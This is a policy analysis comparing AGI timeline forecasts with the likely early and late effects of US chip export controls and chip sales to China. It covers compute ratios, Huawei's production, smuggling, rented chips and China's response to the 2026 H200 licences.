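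In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, their colleague Brendan Halstead gave the Automated Coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. His model had produced 70 and nearly 90 per cent, which he thought too confident. The AI Futures Project also said in August that its forecasts assume progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

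The group then moved its forecast much earlier. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any speed from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had put an even chance on its arriving before 2029. Such a large change, based mainly on one estimate about one company, suggests that the new date could easily move again.

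### Why the dates cannot be averaged

The mean of 2027 and 2050 is about 2038, a year that has no special meaning for either group because the two dates are for different events. The 2027 date is for an automated researcher inside a company, assuming nobody slows down. The 2050 date is for a product on sale, assuming it arrives before 2100.

A median also doesn't show the chance of early arrival, which matters a great deal for chip policy. Two people might both give 2042 as their median, while one thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of AGI before 2030 and the other thinks there is a 2 per cent chance. Even a single survey's median depends on how analysts process the answers. Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's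 answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and 22.3 per cent said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. This standard is much less demanding than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job.

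Forecasters would still disagree about the date of AGI even if they shared a definition of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The review advises planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than to look for the single best date.

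### Three distributions

The table follows that advice. Each row is an illustrative probability distribution for AGI in the broad sense of matching skilled humans, not the stricter senses above. Probabilities are rounded to the nearest 5 per cent because the forecasts are too imprecise for finer figures.

| Distribution | Early: before 2030 | Middle: 2030 to 2035 | Late: after 2035 or never | Inspired by |
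|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 70% | 15% | 15% | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| Middling | 30% | 20% | 50% | Astral Codex Ten, 2026 |
| Slow | 5% | 10% | 85% | Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 |

The fast distribution is based on the November forecast. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, most of the probability of AGI has to fall before 2030. The other 30 per cent allows for a deliberate slowdown, which the forecast excludes, and for the chance that the model is wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is one of the few named people with a comparable view. He raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in November, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

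The middle distribution comes from *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. It gives a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045, and defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Drawing straight lines between those points gives about 32 per cent by the end of 2029 and 52 per cent by the end of 2035. This is one blogger's opinion and has no special authority, but few people publish a full distribution and define AGI, and the median is only about two years later than the one on Metaculus.

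The slow distribution multiplies the panel's 80 per cent by its conditional probability for each date, which gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. The panel published no figures for dates before 2039, so those for 2030 and 2035 are interpolations. The AI Impacts median of 2042 would fall between the slow and middling rows.

### Whether progress levelled off

Measurements since February 2026 contradict the plateau in AI progress that Brookings used as part of its case for selling H200s. METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3.1 hours. The survey's median expert had expected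 3.4 hours by the end of the year. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was growing by 15 points a year.

AI had also been improving before February. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on text-based tasks from American occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models had a success rate of roughly 60 per cent on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the rate was above 70 per cent. The improvement was broad, with little sign of sudden jumps.

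Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had also been too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he rates his own forecasts as too slow too. His result is a reason to give the slow distribution less weight than the number of experts behind it would suggest. It is weaker evidence about the panel's long-run dates, because someone can misjudge next year's coding scores and still be right that the last tenth of professional work will take decades.

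Sceptics can accept all these measurements and still expect AGI to be far off. Models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. Inc. Russia reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, in more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify each step. The proof has passed independent technical checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for a solution, has not recognised it. In most professional work a computer cannot check the answer, and someone must choose a problem worth solving and notice when an approach is failing.

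Some evidence suggests that AI still struggles with the parts of research beyond engineering. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers. Beforehand, seven of twelve co-authors expected that if the agents failed, the cause would be poor creativity and judgement. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4 per cent of researchers thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

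Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are also uncertain. Anthropic staff surveyed in April thought AI made them about four times faster at coding, while a METR study measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR suspected that its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. According to Astral Codex Ten, a shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow progress more than most people expect.

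These objections justify keeping a large probability on late arrival, and the middling distribution assigns it 50%. They do not show that progress had levelled off, so an argument for selling chips now needs some other support.

### The date that matters for chips

For chip policy, the start of rapid AI-driven research may matter more than the arrival of AGI. If AI systems start doing most of the researchers' work, the supply of chips needed to test ideas may limit progress more than the supply of skilled people. A country that withholds chips to gain a lead would then need the effects to show up before AI systems take over that work. Chips sold in 2027 could therefore matter even to someone who expects AGI in 2034.

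Nobody knows how much AI would speed up its own development. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that six years of progress would happen in two within the next few years. Superforecasters gave 8 per cent, but forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. Vague goals and the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm has helped also slow research.

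Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who know more about what their systems can do but also have more incentive to believe in them. The companies are talking as if recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, has begun. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal blog, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". It also reports that OpenAI rated a model "High" for AI self-improvement.

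In the newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's estimate. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed progress down. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows or that fails if the crucial events come later.

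The case for global diffusion depends on a later date, that of widespread adoption, because customers have to use AI before they can become dependent on American systems. Astral Codex Ten gives a 50 per cent chance that the gap between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them will be under ten years, and a 25 per cent chance that it will be under three. Someone could consistently expect automated research in 2029, AGI in 2034 and widespread adoption in the 2040s, and so might worry about China's chips this year and about American market share over the next twenty years.

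None of these forecasts includes a separate date for China. In August the AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones on the Epoch index. If that gap held, China would reach each milestone within a year of the United States, so a forecast of when the first AGI arrives anywhere is little help in estimating how long an American lead would last.

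## What withholding chips achieves, early and late

Refusing an export licence delays Chinese AI only if the would-be buyer fails to find the chips elsewhere and leaves a cluster unbuilt (a cluster is a large group of chips wired together to work on one job). The buyer must then train a weaker model than it otherwise would have, or run a good model for fewer users. If all of that happens, American companies gain some months of lead. Each step takes time, and some of the effect can be lost at each one.

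### From a refused licence to a weaker model

Whether the buyer can find other chips depends mostly on how many Chinese factories can make. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that these factories make far too few, so each imported chip adds to China's total instead of taking a sale from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Events in 2026 fit that view. According to *Глава Huawei*, a Russian news report from ServerNews, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China but that the company cannot make enough even for Chinese customers. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components. Whether American sales would slow Huawei's growth in later years is a separate question.

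In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), Chris McGuire gave the example of Nvidia selling three million H200s to China in 2026, split equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each company would have 750,000, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating when he wrote, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

Without such sales, Chinese clusters are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, now the world's largest. Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in the same region. By Epoch AI's figures, a 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as an H100, so DeepSeek's site would match about 80,000 H100s. That is roughly a tenth of the computing power each company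 would have had in McGuire's example, since the H100 and the H200 calculate at the same speed.

The number of chips matters more here than their quality. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) estimated that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 per cent more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, the best Blackwell chips. A cluster of B30As, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia designed for China, would cost about 20 per cent more. The Chinese government could pay either premium. A rule that blocked only the newest chip and allowed unlimited sales of the previous one would therefore withhold rather little.

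A company that is short of chips can train a smaller model, run fewer experiments beforehand, or train the model it wanted and limit how much people can use it. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a December 2025 technical paper. Huawei's chips fill only part of the gap. DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, and the Institute for Progress reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run after the Chinese government made it work with Huawei. Leading Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mostly to run finished models, but that may be changing. Rimjhim Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027.

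### How long each control takes to work

*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that chip policy comes too late if AGI is near. In the comments, Erich Grunewald, who has researched Chinese chipmaking, estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on them. He summarized the total as one to two years, or less when the company only wants to run a model it already has. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer to have an effect. If the United States had tightened them in 2025, he expected the effect to reach Chinese chip production in the late 2020s and Chinese AI models around 2030. He put the delay for controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip-design software somewhere between those for chips and equipment.

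The table moves his estimates forward to a decision in early 2027 and matches them to the early, middle and late periods in the forecasts above.

| Control tightened in early 2027 | First effect on China's chips | First effect on its models | Arrival dates it can still affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Second half of 2027 | Early 2028 to mid-2029 | The last part of the early period, and the middle period |
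| Memory and design software | 2028 to 2030 | 2029 to 2031 | Mostly the middle period |
| Chipmaking equipment | 2030 or 2031 | 2031 to 2033 | The middle period from about 2031, and the late period |

The dates for memory and design software are only a midpoint between the other two rows, since Grunewald gave no figure for them.

The post's author came to think that export controls probably would matter, but objected that a control whose effects begin in 2030 is useless to someone who expects the decisive events by 2029. The objection is right about new equipment controls and partly applies to chips. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 should expect refusals to sell chips next year to do very little before then. On that forecast, the refusals that matter are those from 2024 to 2026, along with older equipment controls.

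The older controls are a rough check on Grunewald's numbers. Since 2019 China has been unable to buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Grunewald thinks the ban was visibly limiting the Chinese manufacturer SMIC by 2023, after about four years. Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but Huawei had already stockpiled Korean memory, which Epoch AI assumes will run out in 2026. On that assumption, the control takes about two years to reach its full effect. A buyer who sees a control coming can lengthen the delay by stockpiling.

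### The gap that analysts projected

A compute ratio is American AI compute divided by Chinese AI compute. It can compare either the chips each country has installed so far (the stock) or the chips each acquires in one year, and the two ratios are quite different. The Institute for Progress used the chips each country would acquire from production in 2026.

Its October 2025 calculation for the B30A used a forecast that American companies would make chips equal to 26.1 million H100s (26.1 million "H100-equivalents") in 2026. American customers would get three-quarters of them, or about 19.6 million, and customers in friendly countries would get the rest. Chinese companies would make about 630,000. If no American chip reached China, the compute ratio would be 19.6 million divided by 630,000, or 31.

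The Institute for Progress then supposed that smugglers moved 4 per cent of American output to China, the share it had estimated for 2024. China would gain about a million H100-equivalents, well over its own production, and the ratio would drop to about 12. Legal sales would reduce the ratio further.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | Ratio if chipmakers can make extra chips for China | Ratio if China's chips come out of other customers' supply |
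|---|---|---|
| No sales, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No sales, 4% smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American chipmakers sell heavily to China | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The 45 per cent scenario assumes that Chinese companies would hoard chips, perhaps with subsidies, as they did with chipmaking equipment in 2024.

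In December 2025 the Institute for Progress repeated the exercise for the H200. This time the result depended on how American companies used their Blackwells, which can calculate with four-bit numbers. Shorter numbers make calculations faster but less accurate, and the H200 cannot go below eight bits. If American companies stay with eight-bit calculations, they acquire 21 times as much compute as China when no chips are sold or smuggled to China, and between 1.3 and 4.0 times as much when H200 sales are unlimited. If they learn to make full use of four-bit calculations, the ratio is 49 without sales or smuggling and between 2.1 and 6.7 with unlimited sales. The analysis's summary gives the overall range under unlimited sales as 1.2 to 6.7, although the lowest figure in the detailed results is 1.3.

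These projections show what a policy would do if Chinese companies bought as many chips as the scenarios assume. That assumption accounts for most of the spread between 6.7 and 1.3, and it proved wrong for 2026.

### What Nvidia sold and Huawei made in 2026

China bought hardly any H200s. Nvidia said in its second-quarter results that it had begun delivering small batches, which brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, ServerNews reports. By November it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Even in the most cautious sales scenario for the B30A, China would have supplied 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

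Beijing was responsible for much of this, because it restricted imports after Washington had approved them. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", and the Institute for Progress had expected such restrictions to be short-lived or to narrow. The refusal has lasted longer than either expected. If Chinese companies may not buy the chips anyway, an American ban deprives China of nothing and only protects against Beijing changing its mind.

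So 2026 turned out much like the scenario in the table with a ban and some smuggling, though Huawei and Nvidia both produced more than the Institute for Progress had projected. Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. The Institute had projected at most about 600,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and about 16 million for Nvidia.

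The newer estimates give a lower ratio under the Institute's assumptions that other Chinese designers add half as much compute as Huawei, that Nvidia accounts for 63 per cent of American output, and that American customers receive three-quarters of the total. The United States then acquires about 27 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and China makes about 1.3 million, a ratio of 21 instead of 31. If smugglers again move 4 per cent of American output to China, the ratio falls to about 10. The inputs are too uncertain to give either ratio to two digits of precision, but ten to one is a reasonable estimate for new compute in 2026, before counting rented chips.

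### Smuggled and rented chips

Because China makes so little compute itself, smuggling in even a small share of the American supply adds a lot to its total. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. That median is somewhat higher than other analysts' figures, though within their margins of error. Epoch AI also found that trade data alone are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

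These shares depend on China's total compute, which is uncertain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter analysis, one writer added up the known sources of supply and another estimated the total from the compute needed to train and serve China's models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and they compared results only after they had finished. Their agreement is less reassuring because the demand estimate depends on how busy the chips are assumed to be. It starts with a minimum of 558,000 and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is busy 20 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the estimate would be 1.4 million. ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten.

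Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out remote access, the renting of chips abroad. Singh reports that the Institute for Progress expects rented compute to make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Nobody outside the cloud companies can check this projection. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and the writer knows of none that tells the US government. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, companies that the controls are meant to hold back have used some of the best chips. The November 2026 rule is aimed at these rentals.

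Rented and smuggled chips also explain why the stock of compute is less lopsided than one year's production. By Epoch AI's count, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. If Chinese companies also rent a quarter of the compute they use from data centres in third countries, the ratio falls to a little over five to one. Legal sales before and between the bans also added a great deal to China's stock. In 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Huawei made about 200,000 Ascends while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them weakened to meet the American limits.

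### Turning compute into months

A lead in compute matters for AGI only if it produces a lead in models, and analysts who report compute ratios rarely convert them into months. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If both countries' compute grows at that rate, a country behind by a ratio *R* has roughly the compute its rival had ln(*R*)/ln(2.5) years earlier. A ratio of 7 is then a lag of about two years, and a ratio of 31 is a lag of nearly four.

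According to the AI Futures Project's August estimate, Chinese models are about seven months behind. So on this conversion, only a little more than a quarter of China's two-year lag in compute shows up as a lag in its best models.

Several things could explain the difference. Followers can copy published methods and train on the outputs of American models. They can also skip many failed experiments, and the Institute for Progress thinks most of the compute that leading laboratories devote to developing models now goes into experiments rather than training the models they release. *Two Loops*, Ngor Luong's 2026 paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, credits China's open-source approach, which lets its companies build on one another's models and work close to the frontier despite significant limits on compute. And if DePue is right about the Blackwells, the leading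 Chinese companies have much more compute than the national average suggests, so their lag in compute is shorter than two years.

The conversion can be used to estimate how much time withholding chips would gain. Suppose that selling chips on the scale of the most cautious B30A scenario would cut the compute ratio from 10 to 4, and that the ratio stayed there long enough for the stock of chips to reflect it. That 2.5-fold reduction would remove one year of lag in compute. If a quarter of the compute lag carries over into models, withholding the chips adds about three months to the lead in models, and if all of it does, withholding adds a year. Anthropic's hoped-for lead of 12 to 24 months depends on much more than refusing to sell chips.

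The weakest estimate in the case for denial is how much of a lag in chips becomes a lag in models, and that share could rise or fall. According to the Brookings commentary, when the Biden administration imposed its controls in 2022, many experts believed that AI progress was only a matter of more data, larger models and more computing time. McGuire still finds support for that view in the compute used for the largest training runs, which has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If automated research makes compute the main limit, a lag in chips would turn almost fully into a lag in models. But if copying gets easier, or if the next advance comes from an idea that needs little hardware, a ten-to-one advantage in compute might give a lead of a few weeks. Chatham House, which doubts that chip controls alone will slow Chinese AI much, in effect assumes that little of the lag carries over.

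No conversion is needed for running models, because the number of copies a country can run grows in proportion to its compute. If AGI will matter through the number of AI workers a country can deploy, withholding chips looks much more effective than it does when comparing countries' best models.

### How the advantage fades

Withholding chips does less as China replaces foreign chips and chipmaking equipment with its own. McGuire's three million H200s came to about 9 per cent of the compute he expected Nvidia to make in 2026. If Huawei makes 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, selling those chips to China more than triples its new supply. If Huawei made half as much, the same sale would raise that supply by 18 per cent. A ban on chips is therefore useful roughly until Chinese output becomes large, and estimates of Huawei's current output already differ a good deal.

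| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Share of American output |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million chips | Under 3% of Nvidia's, falling to 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million chips | About 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027 |
| Institute for Progress | Equal to 235,000 to 600,000 H100s | 1 to 2% of all American companies' |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s | Under 4% of Nvidia's, 6% at the very most |

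Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives a lower figure, equating 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips to less than 1 per cent of its American competitors' computing capacity. Epoch also gives 750,000, but for one model, the Ascend 950PR, so the lower share probably comes from leaving out Huawei's other chips and dividing by every American company's output.

Analysts who doubted Huawei underestimated how many chips it would make. McGuire tested his argument by assuming that Huawei would make 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, which he described as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. McGuire's conclusion still holds, because even on that assumption he had put Huawei at only 5 per cent of Nvidia.

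High-bandwidth memory probably limits Huawei more than processors do. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, while Huawei needs at most 20,000 a month to make millions of Ascend processors. According to Epoch AI, half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use a slower kind of memory, another third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

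Once the stockpile is gone, China's position may get worse before it improves. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its compute output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Chinese memory factories to grow fast, shrinking Nvidia's advantage in usable memory from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia 99 times Huawei's output, which leaves Huawei at about 1 per cent. Even if Huawei also got ten times China's own supply in smuggled memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028. If this is right, withholding chips becomes more effective over the next two years, not steadily less effective as people usually assume.

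After 2028 the limit shifts from memory to the quality of Huawei's processors. Without EUV machines, SMIC can't get past roughly the 5-nanometre class before 2030, and until then TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, will fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to get round this by stacking layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend chip built that way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips. Epoch concludes that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

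Huawei's schedule is more encouraging for China. In September it brought the Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). McGuire had not expected the 960, Huawei's first chip to beat the H200, until the end of 2027. Huawei also says it has installed more than 1,000 large systems built from Ascend 910Cs, and Morgan Stanley thinks the company is narrowing the gap by connecting more chips into each system, Inc. Russia reports. A launch date doesn't show how many chips Huawei can make, though, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei announced the faster schedule while admitting that supply cannot keep up with demand.

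Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has a bigger goal of more than 70 per cent self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028, with a network of over 2,000 Chinese companies. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, advises taking the prediction seriously. It would not contradict Epoch's forecast, because China could make 70 per cent of what it needs in older chips and equipment while still depending on foreign suppliers for the best memory and lithography.

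No published output estimate covers the years after 2030 in any detail, so the argument about late arrival depends on how soon China can build its own EUV machines. Grunewald expects China to go without them until at least 2030 and plausibly well into the 2030s. He points out that SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, has almost no market share after 23 years. If he is right, equipment controls could still limit Chinese compute in the 2040s. The forum post's author had thought that ten years of heavy Chinese investment could overcome the bottleneck, but defers to Grunewald on the engineering. Either way, chips withheld in 2027 will matter little by the 2040s. Equipment controls may still matter, but only if Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make much of the equipment, keep them in force until then.

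## What selling widely achieves, early and late

A chip that Nvidia sells to Alibaba can add to China's computing power within a year. The United States usually benefits later, because its gain depends on what the customer does after the sale, such as whether its engineers keep using Nvidia's software or whether it buys fewer chips from Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in January 2026 that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Supporters of global diffusion usually have in mind some mix of five gains: money for research, developers tied to American software, leverage over dependent customers, influence over technical standards, and a smaller market for Huawei.

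### Money for research

Chip companies spend part of their revenue on designing the next chip, so a bigger market should eventually produce better chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in its third quarter of 2026. That money pays for extra research only if Nvidia could not have earned it elsewhere.

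The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the new limits on data centres serving Chinese customers might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the rules would not reduce revenue at all, because of the backlog of demand for advanced chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). She had an obvious interest in reassuring them. But if she was right, Nvidia sells the chips that cannot go to Chinese customers to other buyers instead, and selling to China pays for no additional research while the shortage lasts.

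The H200 may be an exception because it is an older product. CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that Nvidia cannot shift production between the H200 and Vera Rubin, since TSMC uses different manufacturing processes and packaging for the two. On that view, H200s made for China do not reduce supply to American buyers, and the income is extra. The argument is weaker for memory, because both chips need high-bandwidth memory from the same few suppliers. Other customers may also want H200s. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) noted that most of the world's largest AI clusters still depended on the H200 and its predecessor.

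Extra revenue takes years to have an effect. Nvidia has already planned its products through 2028, so income from 2027 would mostly help pay for chips that come out around the end of the decade. Revenue from China would matter most if spending on AI slumped and Nvidia had chips left over. A slump is easier to imagine if AGI comes late than if it is about to arrive.

### Software, leverage and standards

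Nvidia's chips run on CUDA, its own software for programming them. A firm that trains its models with CUDA builds up code, tools and experienced engineers. Moving to CANN, Huawei's equivalent, means redoing much of that work, and the amount to redo grows the longer the firm uses CUDA. Chinese officials take this seriously. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a review of Chinese commentary published by a Georgetown University research centre, Wang and Delach quote no sceptics of the idea and cite a July 2025 interview in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, containing a warning that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in. The warning is some evidence that the lock-in is real, though it also helps to justify subsidies for Chinese chips.

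Licensed sales add less lock-in than they appear to, because Chinese developers also use CUDA on smuggled and rented chips, and on weaker Nvidia products that the export rules allow. For example, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Lock-in also has no effect until customers have an alternative. In 2027 many Chinese companies will use Nvidia chips because Huawei cannot make enough. Their habit of using CUDA will start to matter when Huawei has chips to spare, which could be well into the 2030s.

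Leverage can come from licences, which work immediately, or from dependence. Phillips-Robins, then a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, pointed out that the Commerce Department can limit the number of chips in each licence, set an expiry date, or revoke it. Officials could therefore sell H200s in small batches, releasing each one only after Beijing made progress on, say, rare-earth shipments. This can work whether AGI is two years away or twenty, provided Beijing wants the chips. Trump seems to have given away some of this leverage by announcing the H200 sales without getting anything in return.

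Dependence takes years to build, and using it as leverage even once makes customers wary. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 without warning, which exposed Chinese companies that had built their systems around it. In December *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that loosening the rules for a while could not restore trust. A cutoff also does less immediate harm than it would with fuel, because chips already in a data centre keep running and the customer loses only the ability to expand. Chinese regulators worry about something more drastic than a cutoff, and in July 2025 they summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, which the company denied having built. A legal requirement to track exported chips would help American officials catch smugglers but give Chinese officials another reason for suspicion.

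The claim about standards has the least evidence behind it. Tools that most of the world's developers use become a standard in practice, and competitors have to be compatible with them. CUDA already has something like that position. Some supporters also hope that American hardware will spread American norms about how to use AI. But a processor does not determine which model runs on it, so a government could run a Chinese surveillance system on Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins noted that by December 2025, Chinese developers were gaining market share even without easy access to American chips.

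Selling to China can also reduce the United States' influence over other rules. Washington has spent years persuading Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to accept lost business and tension with Beijing for the sake of shared controls. Phillips-Robins expects those governments to ask why they should keep doing so if the Americans have decided that selling is in their own interest. Selling chips to China because AGI is far off could therefore weaken the equipment controls, which need Dutch and Japanese help and are the measure best suited to a long wait for AGI.

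### How China answered the H200

Accounts by CSIS, CNA, Phillips-Robins, and Wang and Delach roughly agree that Beijing had a year to accept or refuse an American offer.

| Date | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let approved Chinese customers buy H200s | Officials consider making buyers explain why Huawei chips would not do |
| January 2026 | BIS starts to review licence applications case by case | Customs officials tell agents that H200s are "not permitted"; the government tells companies to halt orders |
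| Early 2026 | The State Department holds up licences and presses for tighter terms | The government authorises 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but they do not yet place orders |
| July 2026 | Nvidia has licences for limited quantities | Officials reportedly offer companies permission to buy H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all |
| Autumn 2026 | Nvidia reports $2.4 billion of Hopper sales, then stops shipping | Several large internet companies have about 10,000 chips each; about 600,000 more sit in Hong Kong |

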